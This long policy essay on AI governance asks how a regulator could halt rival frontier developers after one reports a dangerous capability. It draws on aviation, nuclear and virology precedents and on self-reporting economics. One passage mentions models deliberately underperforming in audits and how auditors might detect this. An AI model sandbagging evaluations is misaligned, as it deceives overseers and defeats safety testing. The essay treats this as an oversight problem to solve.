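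Test conditions matter as much as thresholds. A model that succeeds at a task on 5 per cent of attempts will usually fail a test that allows one attempt, but given 20 independent attempts, it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Supplying better software tools or switching off the model's refusals can also change the result. The regulator therefore has to run the same test on both models under the same conditions, rather than compare A's score with B's threshold.

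Ayobami proposes a common scale that lists tasks for each level of risk and places a model at a level if it can do any task listed there. One such task is making a research team more than twice as fast at producing state-of-the-art capabilities. He compares this with American bank regulation after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, when the Federal Reserve began to set the scenarios for stress tests that banks had previously designed themselves. But the banks could still use their own models to calculate the effects, and AI developers with the same freedom would still produce results that nobody could compare. His scale also counts unlisted tasks of equal complexity, so placing a model still takes some judgement.

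With a common test, the regulator can ask why A's model has the ability. If the ability came from fine-tuning on A's private virology data, B's model may well lack it. If it appeared as A scaled up methods that everybody uses, B's model will probably have it soon. The cause may also lie outside the model. De Mooy argues that risks increasingly come from systems of agents that share tools, memory and permissions, and that reviews of individual models miss them. In that case the ruling should restrict how models are used, and training could continue.

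The regulator could act most quickly by presuming that every model about as capable as A's has the same ability, but testing them all first would be the most accurate option. The best compromise seems to be a presumption that developers can rebut. The regulator would order the halt before the other models are tested, and a developer could resume work once its model passed the common test.

### Precedents in aviation, nuclear power and virology

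Other regulators already halt whole classes of products because of a finding about one. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory for AI developers, as it is in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

| Case | Dates and duration | Legal basis | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boeing 737 MAX** | 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020; 20 months | Emergency order under federal aviation law | New flight-control software, wiring changes, new procedures and pilot training |
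| **Boeing 737-9 door plugs** | 6 January 2024; inspection method approved after 18 days | Emergency airworthiness directive | An approved inspection of each aircraft, with repairs where needed |
| **Five nuclear reactors** | From 13 March 1979; the first restarted within about three months | Immediately effective orders under the Atomic Energy Act | A new stress analysis of each plant's piping, with any necessary changes |
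| **Gain-of-function research** | 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017; three years and two months | The government's discretion over its own research funding | A new framework for reviewing proposals |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and judges that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. It doesn't have to find the fault in every aircraft. A regulator would need to make nearly the same ruling to trigger an industry-wide pause. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the usual public comment period and bind operators as soon as they receive the directive.

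Even with these powers, the FAA hesitated over the 737 MAX. After a Lion Air crash in October 2018, it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346. China and the European Union grounded the type before the FAA did so on 13 March. The FAA's stated ground was only that similarities between the two flights raised the possibility of a shared cause.

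That is a low standard of proof, and a sensible one for an emergency order. But the MAX grounding covered only one manufacturer's design, and Airbus kept delivering aircraft throughout. The AI equivalent is an order against one company's model. An industry-wide pause would be closer to grounding the Airbus fleet as well.

In 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down five reactors after engineers found an error in a computer program that one firm had used to calculate how piping would withstand an earthquake. The reactors had different owners and manufacturers, but they belonged to one class because their designers had all relied on the faulty method. Two AI developers that train their models by the same dangerous method could form a class in the same way.

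The commission's ordinary system is slower. A company that suspects a safety defect normally has up to 60 days to evaluate it. Once a responsible officer learns that the defect is real, the company has two days to notify the commission. The commission can then send other operators an information notice, which requires no action or reply, or a bulletin, which requests action and requires a written reply.

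Relying on a request can delay the discovery of a serious danger. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracks at one nuclear plant, the commission issued a bulletin asking the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect the same parts by the end of the year. The owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio wanted to wait until its next scheduled shutdown. Officials had drafted an order to close the plant, but as a compromise they let it run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. A regulator that could only ask rival AI developers to pause would be in a weaker position than these officials, who could have issued their order instead.

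The pause on gain-of-function research followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including one with anthrax. It stopped funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, although the accidents had not involved research of this kind. The National Institutes of Health halted 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. The government could act fast because it was withholding its own money, but this also meant that the pause did not cover privately funded work. That makes it a poor model for an industry that funds its own research.

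### The order and the right to challenge it

A halt order has to name the legal power behind it, the activities it stops, its start and expiry dates, and the conditions for release. De Mooy wants every federal review of a model to end in one of five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay pending more evidence, or restriction under an identified legal authority. Each outcome would need written reasons tied to published standards, and only specific technical findings could be kept secret. She notes that export-control rules have long worked this way, with public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware but classified assessment methods.

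The standard of proof should depend on how long the order lasts and how bad the danger is. The game's two-in-three requirement is the loss the pause causes divided by the loss it prevents, so it falls to 10 per cent if the preventable loss is 100. "More likely than not" would be too weak a standard when the requirement is two in three and much too strict when it is 10 per cent. A legislature could require only adequate evidence for an initial 30-day order and something closer to clear and convincing evidence for a renewal.

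Emergency powers usually allow a regulator to issue an order first and hold the hearing afterward. A nuclear operator, for example, can ask to have an immediately effective order set aside on the ground that it rests on suspicion or error rather than adequate evidence. The same rule would suit AI developers, provided that appeals were decided quickly and the halt stayed in force in the meantime. If filing an appeal lifted the halt, the halt would last only a day or two.

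Rival developers need their own hearing. The reporting developer produced the evidence, but the others would be stopped over a model they have never worked with, and De Mooy argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand. CEPA asks what legal authority would let officials require changes at all, and whether a company could ignore the result. Legislators would have to settle both questions in the statute before the first case arises.

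An independent appeal also guards against abuse by the regulator. The AI Futures Project considers judgements about safety more open to political abuse than uniform limits on computing power, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A common halt reduces this danger because it also applies to developers the government favours. But officials could still favour some developers when deciding whose models count as similar and who may restart.

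### Starting again

Developers under a halt should have to prove different things before they restart. The developer that made the finding has a model with a confirmed dangerous ability, so it should have to show that it has removed the ability or can contain it. Alaga and Schuett expect this decision to require an overall judgement of technical and organisational factors, with some discretion for whoever decides. A rival should be able to restart by showing either that its model lacks the ability under the common test or that its safeguards meet the same standard.

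The rules need a default for when the halt expires before anyone has proved anything. De Mooy favours release at the end of a federal review unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its grounds. That is reasonable for rivals' models that nobody has shown to be dangerous, because it pressures the regulator to finish testing them. But the restriction on the model that failed should continue by default, because releasing it automatically would be reckless.

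Letting each developer restart as soon as it meets the standard can penalize the one that reported. Suppose A reported the finding and leads B by 45 days when the halt begins. If B satisfies the regulator after 30 days and A takes 90, B gains 60 days and A ends up 15 days behind because it reported. Requiring both to wait for the slower one preserves A's lead, but B then gains nothing from having prepared well, and a developer that doesn't mind keeping its competitors idle can prolong the halt by working slowly.

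Most of the precedents allowed separate restarts. Airlines returned their 737-9s to service one at a time as each passed inspection, the five reactors restarted separately, and the ten virology projects got individual exceptions. But none of these regulators was trying to protect whoever had reported the problem from its competitors, and a trigger depends on that protection.

A compromise would be to let B restart on day 30 but cap its training at the level where A stopped, until A restarted or a fixed date arrived, say day 120. B would reach A's level on day 75 and wait 15 days for A to restart. A would lose only its lead, B would still gain from being ready, and A could not block the industry indefinitely. The regulator would need a reliable measure of general capability. The AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, plus some private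 tests that developers can't train for. Developers might also make their models underperform on purpose, but the group thinks auditors could often detect this, for instance by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks to see what it can really do.

Halts also tend to last longer than planned. Boeing repeatedly predicted that the MAX would return to service sooner than it did, and the gain-of-function pause had no end date. In the two-developer game, a halt planned for 90 days does more harm than good once it passes day 135. If halts expired automatically and each renewal required a new justification, someone would at least have to notice that a halt was running over.

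Alaga and Schuett worry that capabilities could jump suddenly when a halt ends. If half of all progress comes from better methods and half from larger training runs, and research on methods continues during a 90-day halt, the first models developers train afterwards will gain 45 days of progress at once. Safety work can add to the jump, because some of it also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help to train it. They suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety research during the pause, and capping the capability gains it may produce.

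Developers will also want to use computers that a pause would leave idle. The AI Futures Project proposes that during a temporary pause companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which would stop frontier training and still bring in revenue. Because companies might use this work to improve their own models, the group would have them agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. It lists as a remaining weakness that a company could still generate training data early and store it for later. The group also worries that unused computing power could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed, but considers this less serious for domestic rules because they would not last as long.

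Boeing built up a comparable backlog by continuing to produce the MAX until January 2020, and several hundred finished aircraft were waiting when the grounding ended. The FAA had previously let Boeing certify its own aircraft, but it insisted on inspecting each of these itself. An AI regulator could similarly require tests at set points during the first training runs after a halt, with the power to stop a run partway through, because a test at the end would come after the jump in capability had happened.

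## Which developers the halt would cover

A halt order must name the developers it binds or describe them clearly enough that each can tell whether it must stop. Too narrow a description would let a rival outside it overtake the developer that reported, while too broad a description would cost companies whose models are nowhere near dangerous months of work. Lawmakers could define the group by how much computation a developer uses in training, by its revenue or spending, by what its models can do, or by how closely they resemble the model that set off the halt, or they could let an agency choose. The illustrative timetable for checking a finding left only five days to decide which models count as similar, so the regulator needs a test it can apply quickly.

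### The lines in existing law

Three American states and the European Union already have tests for which developers are covered, but they use them to impose reporting and safety duties, not halts. In the table, an operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

| Law | Training computation | Company size | Who can move the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
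| **California, SB 53** | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | The legislature |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | The legislature |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers | The legislature |
| **EU AI Act** | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption | None | The European Commission, which can also designate models below the line |

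Under the state laws, computation alone determines whether a company is a frontier developer, and those with enough revenue count as large and have more duties. A legislature that built a trigger on these laws would have to choose whether to halt all frontier developers or only the large ones. California's definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a developer that has started a training run and intends to take it past the computation threshold. That is useful for a halt, because a rival may still be training the model that would put it ahead.

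According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's 2025 bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The final act instead adopted California's coverage test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and dropped the distillation clause.

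The New York State Legislature also limited the act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that offering a model to users in one of the three states is enough to bring in practically any major developer in the world. But a halt with the same limits as New York's act would not cover a company that trained a model elsewhere and used it only in its own offices outside New York. Models used this way are the most likely to speed up a rival's research without outsiders noticing. New York also exempts academic research at its universities, but this gap is small as long as universities cannot afford frontier training runs.

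The European threshold is more flexible. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can adjust the threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than new legislation.

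### Why a fixed amount of computation goes stale

A cutoff based on computation is practical because a developer knows roughly how much it plans to use before it starts, and an inspector can compare the developer's account with its hardware and electricity records. Any number will be somewhat arbitrary, but LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the same is true of setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour rather than 66. It accepts that computing cutoffs need regular updating.

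The trouble is that the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the state line, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year (an assumed rate). After t years a developer needs

5 × 10^26 × 3^(−t)

operations, which drops below 10^26 when t = ln 5 / ln 3, or about 1.5 years. From then on, a company could build an equally dangerous model without becoming a frontier developer in any of the three states.

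Distillation further reduces the computation that developers need to match others' models. The think tank IFP, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, but IFP thinks distillation cuts it by about 6.5 months. If capability rises with the logarithm of computation, half the lead corresponds to a factor of √16 = 4. A developer that copies could then match a 10^26 model with about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the state threshold but above the European one. This estimate is rough because IFP compares the computing power of whole companies and has little direct evidence on distillation. Anthropic says its recent countermeasures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find workarounds. If the countermeasures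 keep working, the state threshold will take longer to become outdated.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of a model that a training-compute threshold would have missed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such models also improve when they get more time to think about a question, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count that computation.

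Ball and Ramakrishnan list several unsettled questions about how to count the computation used to train a model, such as whether to include the extra computation when a developer uses one model to write training data for another or restarts a failed run from an earlier point. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which answers part of this, but states with the same numerical threshold could still count differently. Developers also have a reason to design models that stay just below the threshold, and a halt would give them a much stronger reason than a reporting duty does.

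The same compute threshold will also cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A halt that used this threshold in 2030 could stop dozens of developers that were years behind the dangerous model, yet miss a close rival that had used less compute.

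The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both would be good tests for a halt too. But a yearly recommendation followed by a vote is slow when rivals are only a few months apart.

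### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easy to verify, but it is a poor sign of danger. A revenue threshold would miss a research company that has billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell. It would also miss a fast-growing developer for a while, because the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 counts as large only from 2028. Revenue can also overstate the danger. Under these laws, the revenue of a company and its affiliates is combined, so a bank or retailer that trained one unremarkable model with more than 10^26 operations would be a large frontier developer.

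Anthropic proposed a better coverage rule in June 2026. Its framework for federal testing would apply to models above 10^25 operations if the developer either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). The spending criterion would cover a research company with no sales, and counting only AI revenue would exempt most banks and retailers.

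Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies based on their yearly spending on AI research or computing, rather than set a threshold for individual models. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Their approach would cover everything such a firm does, including research methods not yet used in any model. This suits a halt because a developer could not avoid the halt by splitting its work among several smaller models.

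A regulator cannot tell from spending, however, whether a company has the dangerous ability or will soon have it. A halt on every big spender would stop a company that is still a year behind and miss a low-spending imitator that is close to having the ability. The test was designed for general oversight, not for halts, and would work well for a standing list of developers that have to register, keep records and admit testers. The regulator could decide which developers must stop after it has confirmed a finding.

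### Capability, similarity and designation

A halt based on measured capability would track the danger most closely. However, it would wrongly stop a developer whose safeguards already contain its model's dangerous ability, at least until the developer proved this, and it would miss a model still in training that nobody has tested. A general score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, is available sooner than a test of the particular ability, but using it would cause more errors. The halt could cover a rival because its model is good at mathematics and miss a small specialised model that is good at virology.

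Ball and Ramakrishnan object that lawmakers cannot yet write dangerous properties into a statute, because experts disagree about what they are and how to measure them. This is a strong objection to a permanent definition, but a weaker one once someone has made a finding, because the regulator can then point to one specific AI ability and at least one test for it.

A halt that covers only models similar to the one that triggered it works best when the regulator knows what caused the triggering ability, such as a training method the models share. If the cause is unknown, a test based on design would stop weak models that happen to share an architecture and miss a strong one that acquired the ability another way.

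An agency with the power to designate developers could consider all this evidence, including facts that no statute foresaw. It could also favour some companies over others, and it could only designate developers it knew about. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act with four co-sponsors. The bill would give the commerce secretary a version of this power. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". As in the AI companies' draft bill, the word "imminent" would make the power harder to use, especially against a rival still three months short of the dangerous ability.

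Combining these tests seems most practical. The agency would keep a standing list of developers based on their spending, and could add others if it published its reasons. After a finding, the order would cover every listed developer that could reach the same level before the halt ended, and a developer could leave the halt by passing the common test. The agency would therefore need to know how far apart the developers are in capability.

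### How far apart the developers are

In StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He sees his own company's unreleased models, but he also has an interest in describing the race as close, because that makes Anthropic's six-week delay look more generous.

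Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so ChinaTalk's author adds two months to the lead. Many of the strongest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) come from Chinese developers, so seven to nine months is also a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag. The gap varies by ability, and ChinaTalk's author thinks it is smallest in coding by AI agents, which is closely related to both hacking and automated AI research.

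Release dates can also make a rival look further behind than it is. Suppose a rival's latest public model is five months behind the developer that reached the threshold, but its best internal model is only three months behind. A four-month halt that left the rival out would let it pass the threshold. A regulator that relies on public scores will tend to leave out developers with good unreleased models, so it needs access to those models before anything goes wrong.

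### One finding and three developers

Suppose developer A reaches a capability threshold at month 0 and the regulator pauses A there for four months, until it has adequate safeguards. B is three months behind A, and C is eight months behind. All three progress at the same speed when they are not paused. These gaps are invented but close to the estimates above.

If the halt covers only A, B keeps working and reaches the threshold at month 3. When A restarts a month later, it has gone from three months ahead of B to one month behind, and B has spent that month developing a model beyond the level the regulator considered dangerous.

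A common halt stops all three developers from month 0 to month 4. None of them makes progress during that time, so A is still three months ahead of B and eight months ahead of C when work resumes.

Under a stop-at-threshold rule, B catches up much as it did in the earlier 45-day example. It works until month 3, has its safeguards ready at month 4 and restarts level with A, so A loses its whole lead even though B stopped for only one month.

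| | Halt on A alone | Common halt | Stop-at-threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time stopped: A, B, C** | 4, 0, 0 months | 4, 4, 4 months | 4, 1, 0 months |
| **A against B at month 4** | 1 month behind | 3 months ahead | Level |
| **A against C at month 4** | 4 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| **Does anyone pass the threshold during the halt?** | Yes, B | No | No |

The stop-at-threshold result depends on B being ready at month 4. If B began its safety work only at month 3 and also needed four months, it would restart at month 7, and A would get its three-month lead back. A law could force this result by making every developer wait the full four months. But the regulator would be holding B back for three months after B had met the standard, which would be hard to defend on appeal.

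In this example, if the threshold describes the danger correctly, the common halt is no safer than the stop-at-threshold rule. Its advantage is that A loses no ground to the other two companies by reporting. However, it stops work for a combined 12 months across the three companies, compared with five under the stop-at-threshold rule. C accounts for four of the extra seven months, even though it could not have reached the threshold before month 8.

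Leaving C out would therefore make sense on safety grounds. In general, a halt of H months has to cover every developer less than H months behind, plus a margin for measurement errors. With a two-month margin, a four-month halt would cover anyone less than six months behind. If C kept working through the halt, it would end up four months behind A instead of eight, and only one month behind B instead of five. B would have good reason to complain, since it would have lost most of its lead over C by stopping, despite having found nothing in its own model. The regulator could limit that loss by capping C at B's level, which C would reach only at month 5.

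If the halt ran past month 8, developer C would cross the threshold too. The regulator should therefore review the list of covered developers whenever it renews the order and add any that could reach the threshold before the next renewal.

### Released models, open weights and small companies

B may already be selling a model with the ability that A has just found. Customers could keep using that model during a halt on training, but a recall would harm businesses that have built products on it. Developers that run models on their own servers can often take a smaller step, such as blocking the dangerous function or limiting it to vetted users. The regulator should order a full shutdown only if the common test finds the ability and these measures fail. A shutdown would be technically possible. WLRN reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in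 July 2026. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way of suspending them, which could include cutting off users.

Nobody can recall open weights, because anyone may have kept a copy. Halting the leading companies could still do some good while capable open-weight models circulate, because those models lag behind the frontier. If they are seven months behind, they probably do not yet have an ability that has just appeared there, and a four-month halt would end before they gained it. The margin would be smaller for hacking or automated research, where followers are closest. If the common test shows that an open model has the ability, a halt can no longer keep people from getting it, and the time is better spent on defences such as patching software.

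For the same reason, a ban on publishing new weights should cover anyone whose model might have the ability, not only the developers that have to stop training. A small company can fine-tune another developer's open model at little cost. California would probably not count that company as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used.

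Small companies have their own objection to a halt. A startup with enough money for a year would use up a third of it in four idle months, while a large rival could live on income from its other products. Lawmakers have tried to spare small companies, as with the $500 million revenue exemption in California's law. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported this exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. But Lawfare notes that startups dispute that revenue limits free them from the burden of compliance.

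A halt based on how close a developer is to the threshold would not cover most startups, because they build products on other companies' models instead of training frontier models. A few would be close enough to be covered. The regulator could pay for their tests and examine them first, so that a company whose model lacks the dangerous capability would lose days instead of months. Exempting a small company whose model has the capability would be a mistake, because the model is as dangerous as a large company's and the exemption would encourage larger rivals to move their work there.

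## Whether developers would keep testing and reporting

Under such a trigger, a developer's own test result can stop its work. A company that expects this may test less or report less of what it finds. An otherwise well-designed pause might then never begin because nobody reports a finding.

### Four ways a report can fail to appear

A dangerous model may go unreported in four ways. The developer may never run the test. It may run a weak one, with few attempts or poor tools, or train the model to pass. It may read a worrying result leniently, as inconclusive or just below the threshold. Or it may conclude that the model is dangerous and tell nobody outside the company. These cases look the same from outside but need different rules.

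| Failure | Who could notice | Rule that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| **No test** | Anyone who can compare the developer's records with a list of required tests | A duty to test at fixed points |
| **Weak test** | A second team that tests the same model harder | Common test conditions and random retests |
| **Lenient reading** | Anyone with the raw results | A pass mark set in advance, with the raw results going to the regulator |
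| **Withheld result** | Employees and outside evaluators inside the company | A duty to report, backed by fines and protection for staff |

A reporting duty directly addresses only withheld results, and it can make the other failures more likely. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a legal obligation to disclose safety results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

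Lenient reading is hard to police because it need not involve a lie. Suppose the threshold is completing half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model completes 47 out of 100. The developer can truthfully report a score below the threshold. But with so few tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 57 per cent, so the true rate could well be above half. Under Anthropic's old rule, a danger the company could not rule out counted as a finding, so this result would have counted as one.

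Existing laws cover parts of the table. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. California requires large developers to follow the testing plans in their own published frameworks, and forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect many lenient readings.

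### What a report costs the developer

In the two-developer game, each developer's payoff was −10 if both paused and −15 if both continued. A developer with those payoffs would report under an industry-wide trigger even without a fine, because the halt leaves it 5 better off. If the law halted only the developer that reported, it would not report, because its payoff would be −48 if it did and −15 if it didn't.

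Now suppose a developer puts its own expected accident loss at only 3 if both continue and 2 if one does. It may trust its safeguards, or expect most of the harm to fall on people who could never make it pay. Silence then gives it −3. Reporting gives it −10 under a common halt, and −10 − 30 − 2 = −42 if it has to halt alone. If q is the probability that the regulator discovers a hidden finding and F is the fine, the developer reports only if

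qF ≥ 10 − 3 = 7 under a common halt, or

qF ≥ 42 − 3 = 39 if it halts alone.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Fine needed under a common halt | Fine needed if the reporter halts alone |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 70 | 390 |
| **20%** | 35 | 195 |
| **50%** | 14 | 78 |
| **80%** | 8.75 | 48.75 |

These fines are large compared with the loss of 10 from the pause itself. If a real pause cost a developer $1 billion, the fines at a 20 per cent chance of discovery would be $3.5 billion and $19.5 billion. California, New York and Illinois can each fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation. The European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would reach $3.5 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $117 billion or more.

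The figures apply if a developer caught hiding a finding pays only the fine. If exposing the finding also triggered the halt, a developer that was caught would bear the loss from the halt too, and at q = 0.2 the fines needed would fall by a fifth, to 28 and 156.

A developer loses much less by reporting if all developers must halt than if it must halt alone, which supports the case for an industry-wide trigger. But if a report led to no restriction, the developer would lose nothing by making it, and almost any fine for failing to report would be enough to secure compliance. A legislature that attaches a halt to reports should therefore expect fewer of them than one that only collects information. It could reduce this effect by letting developers report early signs of danger without triggering a halt, though they would know that the regulator might follow up.

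The same logic applies to the earlier decision to test. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of having the dangerous ability, and testing would certainly reveal it, a developer that tests and reports honestly expects to lose 0.7 under a common halt (a tenth of 7) and 3.9 if it would halt alone. Even a heavy fine for hiding results doesn't deter a developer from skipping the test, because a developer that never tested has no results to hide. A separate penalty for skipping the test would work. An inspector can easily check whether a required test took place, so q would be close to 1, and a penalty just above 0.7 would be enough under a common halt. That is one-fiftieth of the fine for hiding a finding.

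### Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting

The reporting condition applies a result from the economics of law enforcement. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider people or firms that can gain by doing something harmful, such as discharging a pollutant. An authority examines each firm with probability p and imposes a sanction s if it finds a violation. A firm that confesses pays a smaller sanction r and avoids examination. It will confess if r is no more than ps. For example, if s is 100 and p is one in five, firms confess as long as r is 20 or less.

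If the authority sets r at exactly 20, a firm that pollutes expects to pay 20 whether or not it confesses, so the scheme deters pollution just as well as before. But the authority no longer has to examine the firms that confess. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 firms pollute and an examination costs 5. Examining a fifth of all the firms would cost 1,000, but with self-reporting the authority examines only a fifth of the 700 that did not confess, which costs 700. Kaplow and Shavell prove that any scheme with a positive chance of examination can be improved in this way, as long as processing the confessions is cheap.

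Violations that examiners miss lower the chance of being caught. If the authority examines a quarter of the firms but misses a fifth of the violations at those firms, the chance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent. An AI regulator would have the same chance of catching a dangerous model that its developer had declared safe if it retested one in four such declared-safe models and its team detected dangerous abilities 80 per cent of the time.

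In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority can set r, the penalty for confessing, at any level. A trigger removes much of that freedom because the halt itself penalises a developer that confesses, and in the game that loss is 7 before any fine. The legislature can then adjust only the chance of discovery and the penalty for silence, which the model caps at the offender's wealth. If a court could collect no more than 25 from a developer, a 20 per cent chance of discovery would induce it to report only when its loss from reporting was 5 or less. To induce a report at a loss of 7, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery to 28 per cent.

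The savings are also smaller than in the model, because a regulator has to check a reported finding before stopping an industry. But a developer can report a threshold finding before any harm occurs, whereas a confession in the model usually comes after it, so an early report is worth more here than the examination costs it saves.

Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why some people stay silent in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small. People may underestimate the risk, or not realise what they have done, like a firm that does not know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. And some know they are unusually unlikely to be caught. A developer with an unreleased model on its own computers is often in that last position.

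### Evidence from aviation, pollution control and public health

American pilots have had a protected way to report safety problems since 1976. The FAA had tried to collect such reports itself the year before, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over. It removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database, and the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

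The pilot also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and has had no violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. The system has received more than two million reports.

That total shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers, but a pilot who reports a near miss does not ground the airline, let alone its competitors. The system resembles the case in the game where a report has no consequences, so it is weak evidence of how many people would still report if each report could stop the industry. Because the reports are voluntary, they also do not show how often pilots stay silent.

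Pollution control is a closer comparison, because the companies that report have money at stake. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has waived the whole punitive part of a fine for companies that discover a violation through systematic self-checks, disclose it promptly (now within 21 days), correct it and meet a few other conditions. It waives 75 per cent for companies that meet the other conditions but found the violation some other way. The agency can still recover whatever a company gained by breaking the rule.

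*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compared facilities that disclosed violations under this policy with facilities that did not. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency and scrutiny therefore seem to work together, as Kaplow and Shavell's condition would predict. But the study was observational, and inspectors may have chosen facilities that had more to disclose.

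Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-disclosure policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more likely to concern paperwork than emissions. If AI developers behaved the same way, a regulator would receive many reports about small failures and few about the abilities that could lead to a pause.

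Leniency reduces the penalty for wrongdoing, but a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed test has usually broken no law, so there is no penalty to reduce. The developer instead fears the precaution that follows its report.

The travel bans of November 2021 are a better parallel in this respect. South Africa reported a heavily mutated coronavirus variant to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Within hours, the United Kingdom announced it was suspending flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and by 29 November the United States had barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its ability to detect new variants quickly. South African scientists also warned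 that cancelled flights could cut off the chemicals they needed for sequencing.

The travel bans fell mainly on the region that had reported the variant, although it had already spread. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples from 19 and 23 November, taken before South Africa's report. Similarly, halting only the AI developer that reports a finding would harm that developer, while the danger would continue at any rivals that may already have the same capability. The International Health Regulations, the treaty that requires countries to report such events within 24 hours of assessing them, also require travel restrictions to be no harsher than necessary, but they set no penalty for governments that overreact. The case is evidence that reporting can harm the country that reports. It does not establish that this harm stopped anyone from reporting, since South African scientists continued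 to sequence and publish.

### How promptly AI developers have reported

Evidence on AI developers comes mostly from incidents. A threshold finding that a company successfully hid would leave no public record, so nobody can calculate how often companies hide such findings.

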